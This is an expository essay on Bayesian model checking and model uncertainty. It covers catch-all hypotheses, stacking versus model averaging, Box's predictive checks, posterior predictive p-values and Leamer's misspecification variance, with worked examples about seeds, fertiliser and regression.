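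Lindley's position is coherent, but it does not answer Box's objection, because an investigator who acts on the 0.998 has to forget that it is conditional. *Unforeseen Evidence*, a 2019 paper on decision theory, gives a more precise account of adding a hypothesis. It describes a rule under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities when new ones are added, as Box's three models do. The rule does not determine how much probability a new possibility gets. It also becomes trivial if a person discovers a new dimension of the problem that subdivides all the old possibilities.

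One way to meet Barnard's challenge is to define the catch-all by what it would explain. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) takes this approach to supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that would give every known particle a partner. For each piece of evidence that supersymmetry or a grand unified theory could explain, the model includes the hypothesis that some other viable theory explains it. This connects the hypothesis to definite evidence even though nobody has named the theory. But someone must still choose its prior probability, and it covers only evidence that physicists have already thought to list. Draper also considered a category for "other" and concluded that the problem of how much probability to give it, and where to put it, has no solution.

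### Leamer's stand-in for the unnamed model

Leamer tried to give "something else" a definite form in regression, where an analyst explains one quantity by others. Imagine two rival models of crop yield, one based on rainfall and the other on fertiliser. The unnamed alternative is that yield depends on some third variable that nobody has measured, such as soil quality. If all the explanatory variables follow a joint normal distribution, one can average over the unmeasured one. The result is a composite regression of yield on rainfall and fertiliser together:

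y ~ N(X₁θ₁ + X₂θ₂, σ²I),

where X₁ and X₂ hold the measurements of rainfall and fertiliser, and I is the identity matrix, meaning that the errors are independent with the same variance. The composite may make no theoretical sense, but an analyst can calculate its marginal likelihood. If it does well, the probabilities of both original models fall.

To calculate it, the analyst needs a prior for θ₁ and θ₂, and Leamer calls the choice "something of a mystery", because nobody knows what these coefficients represent. He suggests centring them on zero, since an analyst who left out the third variable presumably thought its effect small. Their variance is harder to choose. In a simplified case, the composite adds one coefficient to an existing model, the noise level is known, and the estimate of the coefficient is z standard errors from zero. If the coefficient has a normal prior centred on zero,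 with a variance of v squared standard errors, the ratio of the composite's marginal likelihood to that of the existing model is

(1 + v)^(−1/2) exp[z²v / (2(1 + v))].

| Prior standard deviation, in standard errors | Ratio in favour of the composite when z = 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 |
| 2.8 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

The same estimate can thus favour the composite by 18 to 1 or the existing model by 11 to 1. Leamer's compromise is to report the largest ratio that any variance would give, here 18. He admits that he does not know whether 10 to 1 or 100 to 1 should prompt a search for a new model, or whether the ratio is useful at all. He adds that economists rarely have two such rival models. The composite also misses the effect of soil quality if soil quality is unrelated to both rainfall and fertiliser, because θ₁ and θ₂ are then zero and the effect becomes part of the noise.

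### Whether the true model is on the list

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith named three situations in which people compare models. In an M-closed problem, one of the listed models is true, though nobody knows which. D'Agostini's six boxes are an example, since the ball certainly came from one of them. In an M-complete problem, the analyst can conceive of the true model but leaves it off the list, perhaps because it is too complicated to compute. In an M-open problem, the analyst knows the true model is not listed and cannot write it down.

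Statisticians disagree about the boundary between the last two. For Yao and colleagues, a problem is M-open even if the analyst lacks only the time or expertise to specify the true model. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) uses the term only when nobody can conceptualise the process that produced the data. The gardener who vaguely suspects the seeds has an M-open problem under either definition.

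Model averaging is designed for M-closed problems, in which the true model is on the list of candidates. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) notes that the standard software makes the same assumption. Commenting on a blog post by his co-author Aki Vehtari, Gelman wrote that the assumption is almost never even approximately true, although it is useful for developing methods.

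### Weighting models by how well they predict

Stacking drops the assumption. It chooses the weights that would have made the combined prediction most accurate, without treating them as probabilities that a model is true. To avoid rewarding a model for data it has already used, one leaves out each observation in turn, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability it gives to the missing one. The weights w_k are non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and maximise

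(1/n) Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_−i, M_k),

where y_−i stands for all the observations except the i-th.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with measurements from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same variance and whole-number means from 1 to 8. If the candidates are equally probable at first and 100 measurements average exactly 3.4, the odds on a mean of 3 against a mean of 4 are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Averaging therefore amounts to choosing the model with mean 3. With a very large sample, stacking gives that model a weight of about 0.62 and the model with mean 4 a weight of about 0.38. This combination has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.01 from the true distribution, compared with 0.08 for the single model. It is still wrong, because no weighted combination of the candidates is exactly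 normal with a mean of 3.4.

Listing a model twice also doesn't change the stacked prediction. In model averaging, if someone lists the model with mean 4 twice and gives every entry the same prior probability, that model's weight doubles relative to the others.

A Bayesian can obtain a similar blend with a mixture model, in which each observation may come from a different candidate and the proportions are unknown parameters. In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, with samples of at most 50, such a model took about 30 times as long to fit as stacking and predicted less well.

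A blend does not always predict better than a single model. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write statistical models to predict the annual losses of American counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires, with 250 candidates for each hazard. For each hazard, they fitted the usable candidates to 20 counties, weighted them using a form of stacking that penalises departures from the averaging weights, and tested the predictions on 10 other counties.

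| Task | Largest weight, averaging | Largest weights, stacking | Test score, averaging | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland floods | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfires | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Higher scores are better, and the differences are negligible. For hurricanes, stacking gave practically no weight to the model that averaging had treated as certain, yet the two methods predicted almost equally well. The averaging weight of 1.000 therefore didn't reliably show how much better that model was than the others. But Bhide and colleagues do not claim that the stacking weights measure the real uncertainty either.

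Stacking treats the observed data as a sample of what the future will bring. In *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Vehtari warns that this can fail badly for rare events. If a survey of hundreds of people finds nobody with a disease, leaving out one healthy person at a time does not test how well a model predicts illness. Stacking's Bayesian justification is also limited. In *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, Le and Clarke (2016) proved that with enough data stacking becomes the best Bayesian decision in M-complete problems, but they could not extend the proof to M-open problems, where convergence to the right answer is undefined. Stacking can also only combine models that somebody has listed, so it would not have found Box's fourth model.

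### Very flexible priors

Instead of a short list, a Bayesian can use a nonparametric prior, which covers so many distributions that no fixed number of parameters can describe them. The best-known example is the Dirichlet process. The user chooses a starting distribution G₀ and a number α that expresses how firmly they hold to it. After n observations, the probability that the next one falls in a set A is

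[α G₀(A) + number of observations so far in A] / (α + n).

Suppose a laboratory starts from a standard normal distribution for an instrument's errors, with α = 10, and 5 of the first 100 errors are larger than 4 in absolute value. The normal distribution gives an error that large a probability of 0.00006. After these data, the laboratory's probability that the next error is also that large is (0.0006 + 5)/110, or 0.045. The laboratory didn't have to think of Student's t or any other alternative beforehand, so this is a good answer to Box for doubts about the shape of a distribution.

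It is no help with the machine that printed alternating 0s and 1s, because the Dirichlet process still treats the observations as exchangeable.

One could put a prior on every possible probability distribution for whole sequences. Draper shows why this does not work without strong opinions. Ten binary results can come out in 1,024 ways, so a completely general model has 1,023 unknown probabilities, and the analyst sees only one sequence. If the prior treats all the sequences alike, each has a probability of 1/1,024. Either outcome then has a probability of one half on the next result, whatever came before, so a person with this prior cannot learn any pattern even though the prior excludes none.

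To learn, the person must consider some patterns more probable than others. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer program could express. It gives each hypothesis H a weight of 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes H. Strict alternation needs only a short program, whereas a hypothesis that lists the observed results needs a long one and gets a tiny weight. The weight does not depend on when anyone thought of the hypothesis, so in theory the problem of new hypotheses disappears. But no procedure can calculate K(H) for every hypothesis, so people have to approximate the prior by searching a limited set of programs, which may not include the model they need.

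## Box and the checking of a model against its own predictions

A person whose list of models leaves out the right one can still notice that the listed models predict badly, and George Box built his account of statistics around this possibility. *Sampling inference, Bayes' inference, and robustness in the advancement of learning* (Box 1980) describes scientific learning as an alternation between estimation and criticism. In estimation, an investigator provisionally accepts a model and works out what the data imply about its parameters. In criticism, the investigator asks whether data like these could plausibly have come from the model. Box thought that Bayes' theorem completely solves estimation, but he argued that criticism needs the reasoning behind significance tests, which compare the observed data with other data that could have occurred.

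### Two ways to factor a model

One can factor the joint distribution that Box calls the model in two ways:

p(y,θ) = p(y|θ) p(θ) = p(θ|y) p(y).

The first product is the sampling model times the prior. Once the data are observed, the second separates the two kinds of inference. Estimation uses the posterior p(θ|y), and criticism uses the predictive distribution p(y). The posterior can't also be used for criticism, because good and bad fits can lead to the same posterior, as they did for the coin.

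A small p(y) means little by itself, because every outcome is improbable if there are enough possible outcomes. Box therefore adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes that the model made no more probable than the observed one:

Pr[p(y) ≤ p(y observed)].

If this total is very small, nearly all of the model's predictive probability lies on outcomes more probable than the one observed. Box makes the same comparison for any feature of the data that interests him, such as a pattern in the residuals (the differences between the observations and the fitted values).

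Box's best-known remark is that all models are wrong but some are useful. In *More Auditing*, the philosopher of statistics Mayo (2018) cites page 202 of a 1979 paper by Box for the second half of the remark. Box regarded the assumptions at each stage of an investigation, including the prior, as subjective guesses worth entertaining. A posterior calculated from such guesses needs a separate check on them. Box wanted this check to reveal which faults were worth pursuing, since it can't be a search for the true model if every model is wrong. The statistician David Cox found the slogan unhelpful because the word "model" already implies simplification. Mayo agrees that the slogan is trivial if it means only that models simplify.

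### Ten trials and a regression

Box illustrated his check with the ten trials and the Beta(4,16) prior. If eight of the ten succeed, the posterior is Beta(12,18), whose mean of 0.4 lies between the prior mean of 0.2 and the observed rate of 0.8. It gives a probability of only 0.013 to rates above 0.6. Nothing about this posterior looks odd. Someone who began with a Beta(8,12) prior, which has a mean of 0.4, and then saw four successes in ten trials would have the same posterior, even though their data matched their expectations perfectly.

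The predictive distribution distinguishes the two cases. For the person with the Beta(4,16) prior, eight successes had a probability of 0.0011, and only nine and ten were less probable. These three probabilities add up to 0.0013, and Box concludes that the model, and in particular the prior, is in doubt. For the person with the Beta(8,12) prior, four successes was the most probable result, so the same sum includes every possible result and equals 1.

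For three successes, Box prints a total of 0.42, but his own formula gives 0.49. The only outcomes more probable than three successes were one success (0.261) and two successes (0.245), so the other nine outcomes total 0.494. The error doesn't affect his conclusion that three successes give no reason to question the model.

If the prior is concentrated almost entirely at 0.2, the check becomes the ordinary significance test of whether the rate is 0.2. Box suggested such a prior might suit the spins of a well-balanced five-sided top. Bayes' theorem would leave the estimated rate at 0.2 whatever happened, but eight or more successes would have a probability of only 0.00008. He considered this the most satisfactory justification for the standard significance test.

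His other example is ridge regression, which pulls the estimated coefficients of a regression towards zero to make them more stable. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to giving the coefficients a normal prior centred on zero. A larger setting pulls harder and means a narrower prior. Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard, who introduced the method, chose a setting of 0.25 for a regression with ten explanatory variables. Box compared the size of the unadjusted estimates with the size expected from this prior and the errors in the data combined. If the model were right, the ratio, an F statistic, should be close to 1, and a value of 3.59 or more would have a probability below 0.01. The ratio was 3.59. The estimates were too big for the prior, so Box rejected the setting.

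In both examples the posterior averages the information from the prior and the data, while the check measures how far apart they are. Box makes a similar point about outliers. If a model allows each run of an experiment a small chance of having gone wrong, the posterior will give an outlier less weight, and the predictive distribution will show that it is unusual. Allowing a chance of 0.005 per run changed the estimates substantially in an experiment with one or two suspicious values, but hardly changed them in another experiment without any.

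### A bad prior or a bad sampling model

Eight successes in ten are no embarrassment to the binomial family, since it includes a rate of 0.8, which makes eight the most probable count. The conflict is between the data and the prior. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, call this prior-data conflict and argue that analysts should look for it only after checking the sampling model. For yes-or-no trials with t successes, their approach amounts to splitting the model into three factors:

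p(y,θ) = p(y|t) p(t) p(θ|t).

The probability of the order of the results given their total, p(y|t), depends only on the sampling model. The predictive probability of the total, p(t), reveals conflict between the prior and the data. The posterior, p(θ|t), is used to estimate θ.

The order of the results provides the check needed for the machine that prints alternating 0s and 1s. A person who judges its results exchangeable must consider all 252 arrangements of five 0s and five 1s equally probable. Only two of these alternate strictly, so ten alternating results have a probability of 0.008 given their total. For twenty results, the probability is about 0.00001. These figures are the same for every exchangeable opinion. The total number of 1s would not have raised suspicion, because a uniform prior makes every total equally probable.

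The two faults also differ in that more data reduces the influence of a badly placed prior but would not make the alternating machine's results exchangeable. If 80% of the seeds go on germinating, the posterior mean from the Beta(4,16) prior rises from 0.40 after ten seeds to 0.70 after a hundred and 0.79 after a thousand. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the conclusions with those from a noninformative prior, and ignoring the conflict if the difference has no practical importance.

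Some subjective Bayesians would not abandon a prior that represents their beliefs just because the data conflicted with it. Evans and Moshonov accept that someone may take this position, but think the conflict is still worth knowing about, particularly if other people will use the results. This seems reasonable, since a reader who does not share the prior could not otherwise tell that a posterior mean of 0.4 came from eight successes in ten trials.

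Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, recommend a similar order for normally distributed measurements: examine the residuals first, then the prior for the variance, then the prior for the mean, and draw conclusions from the posterior only if all the checks are satisfactory. They apply this to a textbook example with ten measurements, where the average was 4.20 and the prior mean was 2, but the prior was wide enough for the difference to be unremarkable. Nobody can examine the residuals, because the textbook reports only the average and the scatter.

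Dawid raised a difficulty about vague priors. Suppose an analyst who wants to assume very little about a success rate chooses Beta(0.01, 0.01), which hardly affects the posterior. Before ten trials, this prior gives a combined probability of 0.97 to no successes and ten successes. Three successes would then fail Box's check, because the outcomes no more probable than that have a total probability of about 0.01, although the posterior mean would be a sensible 0.30. Bailey and Box reply that the predictive distribution accurately reflects a prior that spreads the logarithm of the odds over an enormous range. They are right, but this means that a prior can make absurd predictions even when it does no harm to estimation. Box's check is therefore most useful to analysts whose priors are meant to express what they actually believe.

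### Simulating data from a fitted model

Analysts with conventional priors can use posterior predictive checks, which ask whether the model resembles the data after it has learned from them. Donald Rubin and others developed the idea, and Gelman and Shalizi make it central to their account of Bayesian statistics. Suppose a gardener plants 100 trays of ten seeds, each with the merchant's mixture of five dead and five live seeds. In all, 300 seeds germinate, no tray has more than five seedlings, and the variance of the counts is 1.2. The gardener knows nothing about the mixture and fits the binomial model with the Beta(4,16) prior. The check has four steps:

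1. Draw a germination rate from the posterior, Beta(304,716).
2. Simulate 100 new trays with that rate.
3. Calculate some feature of the simulated data, such as the highest count in any tray.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and see how often the simulated feature is at least as extreme as the real one.

| Feature | Observed | Simulations at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of seedlings | 300 | about one half |
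| Highest count in any tray | 5 | about 1 in 100 |
| Variance of the counts | 1.2 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

The simulated trays vary more than the real ones. The gardener can see this without having thought of dead seeds. The direction of the error is also a clue to the cause, because counts vary less than binomial counts if some seeds never germinate and others usually do.

In practice Gelman and Shalizi prefer graphs to probabilities. Gelman and the political scientist Gary King studied how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias, the advantage one party gets from the way votes translate into seats. They began with the usual regression of the bias after an election on the bias before it, with parallel lines for states that had and had not redrawn their districts. This model assumes that redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount. When they plotted the data, the line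 for states without redistricting was much steeper. They then fitted a model with different slopes and found that redistricting mainly brought the bias closer to zero, whichever party had been ahead. The parallel-lines model could not have represented this effect.

Gelman and Shalizi stress that the graph discredited the first model before anyone had specified the second. They see the same thing in physics, where the orbit of Mercury and other anomalies had made it clear by the early twentieth century, even before relativity and quantum mechanics, that some part of Newtonian physics would have to change. Physicists today agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics can't both be exactly right, though they have no replacement. In statistics, researchers could see that some fitted models of social networks were wrong before they had better ones, because the models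 produced two kinds of network, both very unlike the real one, whose average happened to match it.

### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check fits the model to the data before testing whether the same data are surprising, which makes surprises harder to find. When eight of ten seeds germinate, Box's check gives a probability of 0.0013 for eight or more seedlings. The posterior, Beta(12,18), has already moved towards the data, so trays simulated from it contain eight or more with probability 0.026, about twenty times as high.

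*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) shows that the effect can be far worse. Suppose ten measurements have a known standard deviation of 1, and the prior for their unknown mean is normal, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The average of the measurements is 15, three prior standard deviations from 0. Box's check gives 0.003. A posterior predictive check based on the distance between the average and the unknown mean gives a value just under one half, because the posterior is centred very near 15. With a flat enough prior or enough data, this check gives one half whatever the average is.

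Hjort and colleagues therefore object to reading these values on the usual scale. Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light in 1882 include two very low ones, and a check of the smallest measurement clearly rejects a normal model. A check for asymmetry among the remaining measurements gave a value of 0.26, from which Gelman and colleagues concluded that chance could easily explain any asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues recalculated the value as 0.208 and pointed out that nobody can tell whether this is surprising without knowing how often the model would produce a value that low.

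Their remedy is to simulate many data sets from the prior and sampling model, compute the posterior predictive p-value for each, and report the proportion of these p-values that are no higher than the one from the real data. For the eight seedlings, this again gives 0.0013. But the calibrated value depends heavily on the prior, so Dawid's difficulty applies to it too. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge the controversy and answer that all sides agree on the main point, that such probabilities can be used to reject a model without a specific alternative. The objection still shows that a p-value near one half is weak reassurance, particularly for a feature that the model was fitted to reproduce.

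### Results that did not occur

According to the likelihood principle, all the information the data carry about θ is in the likelihood function, so two experiments with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions about θ. Suppose one gardener plants a fixed ten seeds and eight germinate, while another plants seeds one at a time until eight have germinated and needs ten. Both likelihoods are proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ)², so with the same Beta(4,16) prior both gardeners have a Beta(12,18) posterior.

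Box's check gives 0.0013 for the gardener with the fixed number of seeds and 0.040 for the other. The second value is higher because it also counts cases where 127 seeds or more were needed, which were no more probable than needing ten. The check therefore depends on results that neither gardener saw and on a plan that did not affect what happened in the soil.

Box answers that the likelihood principle applies to estimation within an assumed model, but not to criticism, in which the model itself is in doubt. The likelihood compares values of θ within the model, so it can't show whether all of them are wrong. To find that out, one has to consider what other data the model could have produced. Lindley, who accepted the principle, wrote that it applies only once the data are in, and that some aspects of choosing a model beforehand require considering several possible data sets.

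Mayo thinks Box's answer also counts against the likelihood principle in estimation. If unobserved results matter when one checks a model, she asks, why should they stop mattering when one uses it to estimate an effect? An experimenter who keeps collecting data until an effect looks convincing can be sure of finding one, even if it doesn't exist, and the posterior doesn't depend on this stopping rule. The danger is real with flat priors but much smaller for someone who gives "no effect" a prior probability of one half. If there is no effect, the chance that their posterior probability for "no effect" will ever fall below 5% is at most 1 in 19, however long the experiment continues. Box can therefore keep the likelihood principle for estimation, provided the prior gives substantial probability to "no effect".

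### Choosing what to check

The total across the hundred trays looks ordinary, but the variance looks very strange. No theorem determines which one the gardener should check, and anyone who searches long enough can find some feature that looks strange. If nothing is wrong, twenty independent checks that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

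Bailey and Box recommend adding checks for particular faults to the overall check. If an investigator suspects that laboratory temperature affected the measurements, they should look for a relation between temperature and the residuals. Gelman and Shalizi choose which features to check based on how they want to use the model, and look for errors that would spoil a particular conclusion. For the hundred trays, that means checking the total if only the average yield matters, and the highest count if someone needs six seedlings from a single tray.

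This makes the choice depend on purpose, but it doesn't remove the risk of false alarms. Box knew that people can see some pattern in almost any data, and he wanted to use the predictive distribution to identify which patterns stand out from the noise. He did not intend a formal test with a fixed significance level, so a false alarm only leads the investigator to spend some time on a useless idea, which is less harmful than rejecting a good model.

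### "Compared to what?"

Leamer's more basic objection is that a Bayesian can only say that one model is better than another. Data may be improbable under a model but even less probable under every sensible rival. The gardener who considered only germination rates of 0.2 and 0.3 had no reason to abandon 0.3 for 0.2 after eight successes in ten, because that result was even less probable under 0.2.

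Leamer then describes a case that is a problem for his own argument. A teacher points out that two of the ten students in a class share a birthday. The students are surprised and begin to wonder whether something other than chance brought them together. The teacher then explains that the probability of a match among ten people is 0.117, and the students lose interest. They reacted first to a wrong estimate of the probability of a match under pure chance and then to the correct one, and they never mentioned an alternative. Leamer considers whether they had an intuitive sense of the alternatives and of how well these would explain a match, but he doubts it.

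The students' reaction makes sense even if all evidence is comparative. No rival explanation can give a match a probability above 1, so a match can favour a rival by a factor of at most 1/0.117, or 8.5. Perhaps the students confused the probability of a match with the chance that someone shares one particular student's birthday, which is 0.024 and would give a limit of 41. A low probability therefore shows how much a better model could gain, even if nobody knows what that model is. For eight or more successes under the Beta(4,16) prior, the limit is over 700.

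An improbable result in a check can indicate that a search for a better model might be worthwhile, but it does not show that one exists. If the gardener looks and finds nothing plausible, the result may have been bad luck, and Leamer's question has no answer. The probability the check produces is not the probability that the model is wrong.

### Large samples

Another objection, which Leamer takes from a 1938 paper by Joseph Berkson, is that no model is perfectly correct, so every model fails with enough data. Diagnostic tests would then be elaborate schemes for measuring the sample size. Suppose a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time. A check after 100 tosses will hardly ever detect the bias. After ten million, the proportion of heads will typically be about six standard deviations from one half, and the fair-coin model will fail decisively. Yet someone who uses that model to price tickets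 that pay $1 on heads will misprice each one by a tenth of a cent.

Gelman and Shalizi accept the premise. They built their models and know what shortcuts they took, so they want to find out how a model fails and whether the failure matters, not to show that it is false. A probability alone can't show this, because it depends on both the size of the fault and the amount of data. A graph or an estimate of the discrepancy can, and for the coin it would show a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

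Mayo describes how a failed model check taught Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern significance testing, something about insects. Neyman wanted to model the number of larvae on plots in a field to help with pest control. He first tried the Poisson distribution, which would be appropriate if the larvae's positions were independent of one another, but it fit the counts badly. A biologist explained that moths lay their eggs in batches and that young larvae crawl slowly, so a plot with one larva will probably have several from the same batch. Neyman devised a new distribution for such clusters, which he knew was also false but which was adequate for his problem.

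### Whether a check is an inference

Many Bayesians who insist on coherence are willing to look at residuals but deny that this is statistical inference. Bruce Hill, a subjective Bayesian whom Leamer quotes, held that the likelihood of a model does not depend on how anyone came to think of it. On this view, a check is an informal search for hypotheses, and Bayesian reasoning resumes when the search produces one. Mark Schervish, whom Gelman and Shalizi quote, wrote that anyone willing to consider models outside the current set should add them and calculate a new posterior. According to Mayo, other Bayesians use significance tests when they have no alternative model and return to comparing models when they have one.

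This reading preserves coherence at any one time, and it fits the gardener who sees the strange variance and then thinks of dead seeds. But it means that Bayesian theory doesn't cover the decision to search for another model. Hill seems to have accepted this, since he knew of no theory that offered "a formal way to facilitate scientific creativity". The reading also doesn't settle what someone should do if they search and find no alternative. Lindley would have them keep using their best model, while Bailey and Box would warn them that the posterior now describes the parameters of a model of questionable relevance. The warning is more useful to anyone about to act on the result, and it doesn't require them to have another model.

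Mayo agrees with Box that checking is inference but thinks he left it without a proper justification. Box has no posterior probability to support the conclusion that a model is adequate when it passes a check. Mayo argues that passing supports a model only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have exposed a fault if there had been one. By this standard, three successes in ten support the Beta(4,16) prior only weakly. At the usual 5% level, the model passes Box's check with any count up to five. If the real germination rate were 0.5, which is almost impossible under this prior, the model would still pass 62% of the time. Mayo's standard is a useful supplement to Box because it prevents investigators from counting a pass as strong support when the model was very unlikely to fail.

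Leamer draws the line between estimation and criticism differently, reserving the word "criticism" for a check that leads to a change nobody could have predicted. Most diagnostics that economists use lead to a predictable response. If the Durbin-Watson statistic suggests that successive errors are correlated, for example, the economist switches to a model with correlated errors. Leamer counts this as one step in a complicated method of estimation, which analysts could have planned in advance and should evaluate as a whole.

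The standard response to a failed check can also be wrong. Mayo describes a regression in which the econometrician Aris Spanos used a variable he kept secret to explain the population of the United States from 1955 to 1989. It explained 99.5% of the variation. But the residuals changed direction less often than independent errors would, and the Durbin-Watson statistic also indicated a problem. The standard correction would have assumed one particular relation between successive errors, although the test had not checked any other explanation. Plots showed that both series rose over time, so the assumption of a constant mean had failed. Spanos added a time trend to the model before testing its other assumptions.

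## Leamer on bias the data cannot reveal and on searching for a model

Spanos found the missing time trend by looking at his data, and economists usually try several models before they report one. Leamer thought that the theory they taught took no account of this. As a graduate student at the University of Michigan from 1967 to 1970, he watched the economics faculty build a model of the economy in the basement and teach econometric theory on the top floor. The theory assumed a known model, Leamer recalls in *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, while the same people downstairs were searching for one. By the hundredth model, standard errors and t-statistics have lost their meaning. (A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and economists usually take an effect seriously if it exceeds about 2.)

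Hoover (2012), in *The Role of Hypothesis Testing in the Molding of Econometric Models*, reports Michael Lovell's calculations of how quickly the chance of a false discovery rises with the number of candidate variables. If none of the variables is related to the outcome and a researcher tries them in pairs until one passes a test at the 5% level, the chance is 5% with two candidates, 40% with twenty and 92% with a hundred.

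Refusing to search for a model does not prevent wrong conclusions. Hoover describes a simulated series of 100 values with a true mean of 10, in which each value depends strongly on the one before. A model that treats the values as independent gives a 95% interval for the mean of 8.7 to 9.6, while one that includes the dependence gives 6.9 to 11.4. A researcher who insisted on the first model would reject the true mean with misplaced confidence.

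Leamer was also taking courses in Bayesian statistics, and the Bayesian approach seemed to him to offer a logic for the modeling done in the basement. But he came to think that Bayesians who take a prior for granted resemble the theorists who take a model for granted. Since nobody can commit to one prior, the search for a model becomes a search for a prior.

### Fertiliser and sunlight

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, starts with a farmer who wants to know how much fertiliser increases yields. The yield of plot i depends on its fertiliser F and its light L:

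Y_i = α + βF_i + γL_i + U_i,

where U_i stands for everything else and has no relation to fertiliser. The farmer has not measured the light. If plots with fertiliser F receive r₀ + r₁F units of light on average, their average yield is

(α + γr₀) + (β + γr₁)F.

A regression of yield on fertiliser therefore estimates β + β*, where β* = γr₁ is the bias. Suppose fertiliser adds 3 kilograms to a plot's yield, each extra hour of sun a day adds 4, and fertilised plots get half an hour more sun a day. The regression will estimate the effect of fertiliser as 5 kilograms, however many plots there are.

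A farmer who did not assign the fertiliser at random can believe that β* is small, but can't sensibly assume that it is exactly zero. Leamer expresses this belief as a normal distribution for β* with mean zero and variance M, the misspecification variance. The regression estimate b differs from β by the bias plus the usual sampling error, which has variance S. If the two are independent, their variances add:

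variance of b − β = S + M.

With a flat prior on β, the farmer's posterior for β is normal with mean b and variance S + M. The estimate stays where it was because the farmer does not know the direction of the bias. (Leamer's full version treats the intercept in the same way, so his S and M are matrices.)

Suppose the sampling variance is 1/n for n plots and M is 0.01, so the farmer thinks the bias is probably less than 0.1 in either direction.

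| Plots | Usual standard error, √S | Total, √(S + M) | Chance that the usual 95% interval contains β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.224 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.141 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1005 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1000 | 1.6% |

The last column gives the farmer's probability before seeing the data. With 10,000 plots, someone who shares the farmer's beliefs about the bias should expect the usual interval to miss. In a biased study with M = 0.01, 100 plots are as informative as 50 in an unbiased one, 10,000 are as informative as 99, and no number is more informative than 100.

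This differs from the error in width that the sandwich formula corrects. As the sample grows, b approaches β + β*, the slope of the closest false model. The sandwich formula describes how far b is likely to be from that slope, and M describes how far the slope is likely to be from the effect the farmer wants to know.

### Why more data do not help

The likelihood depends only on the sum of β and β*. Any given data set is as probable under an effect of 3 with a bias of 2 as under an effect of 5 with no bias or an effect of 7 with a bias of −2. Leamer concludes that the data contain no information about the size of the bias and that M is purely a matter of prior opinion.

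A farmer with an informative prior for β can learn a little about the bias, but only through that prior. Suppose the farmer's priors for β and the bias β* both have mean zero, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1, and an enormous sample fixes their sum at 0.5. The farmer should attribute 0.4 to the fertiliser and 0.1 to the bias, because the prior variances are in the ratio of four to one. The standard deviation of the bias falls from 0.1 to 0.089 and stays there. A farmer with the two variances swapped would attribute 0.4 to the bias, and more plots of the same kind would not bring the two farmers closer to agreement.

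A subjective Bayesian can hold these opinions coherently, since β, β* and the data have a joint distribution. The farmer doesn't have to name the missing variable, whereas the analyst who doubted that errors were normal had to specify other error distributions. Nor does the farmer need a probability for the data under "something else", as Savage's catch-all hypothesis required, because specifying M takes only an opinion about how far something else could move one number. Engineers who calibrate computer models use a more elaborate version of this idea, called model discrepancy.

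The drawback is that the analyst must choose a value for M and cannot estimate it from the study itself. In every large sample, a reader who chooses M = 0.04 will have an interval about twice as wide as one who chooses M = 0.01. In some fields one could learn about M by comparing old nonexperimental estimates with later experiments on the same questions, but this helps only someone who judges the new study to be like the old ones.

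A large M can also protect a belief from any evidence. Economists who find that people buy more of a good as its price rises usually blame a bias in the regression and keep the theory that demand falls with price. Leamer compares M to what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a "protective belt" around the central propositions of a science. Suppose the estimated effect of price on demand is +0.3 with a standard error of 0.05. If M is zero, the estimate is six standard errors from zero and is strong evidence against the theory. If M gives the bias a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate is about one standard deviation from zero. Either choice of M can be reasonable, but someone who chooses M after seeing the estimate can defend almost any belief.

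M also covers only one kind of fault, a fixed shift in a coefficient. If yields rise with fertiliser up to a point and then fall, there is no single correct slope for β to represent. Leamer notes that a farmer who believed in the straight line would buy either no fertiliser or an unlimited amount, depending on its price. Adding a squared term only postpones the problem, because for any fixed polynomial, some set of observations will make its conclusions look silly. He infers that nobody really believes a model with a finite number of parameters.

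### Rulers and micrometers

Once S is much smaller than M, a larger sample is a waste of money. Leamer imagines a room of volunteers who measure the width of a coin with rulers. Their average is 1.325 millimetres, with a standard error of 0.013. Three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but a micrometer would be a better way to measure the width.

Medical researchers reached this point when studying cholesterol. The Japanese ate less of it than Americans and had less heart disease, but they differed from Americans in many other ways. Pigs on a high-cholesterol diet developed blocked arteries, but the same might not be true of people. More observations of either kind would not have removed these doubts, so researchers turned to a randomised experiment, which was more expensive.

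Another way to reduce M is to combine studies whose biases are independent. If two such studies of 10,000 plots each have M = 0.01, their average has a total standard error of 0.071, compared with 0.100 for a single study of 20,000 plots. Leamer's best example was Milton Friedman's work on consumption and permanent income, and he had trouble finding others.

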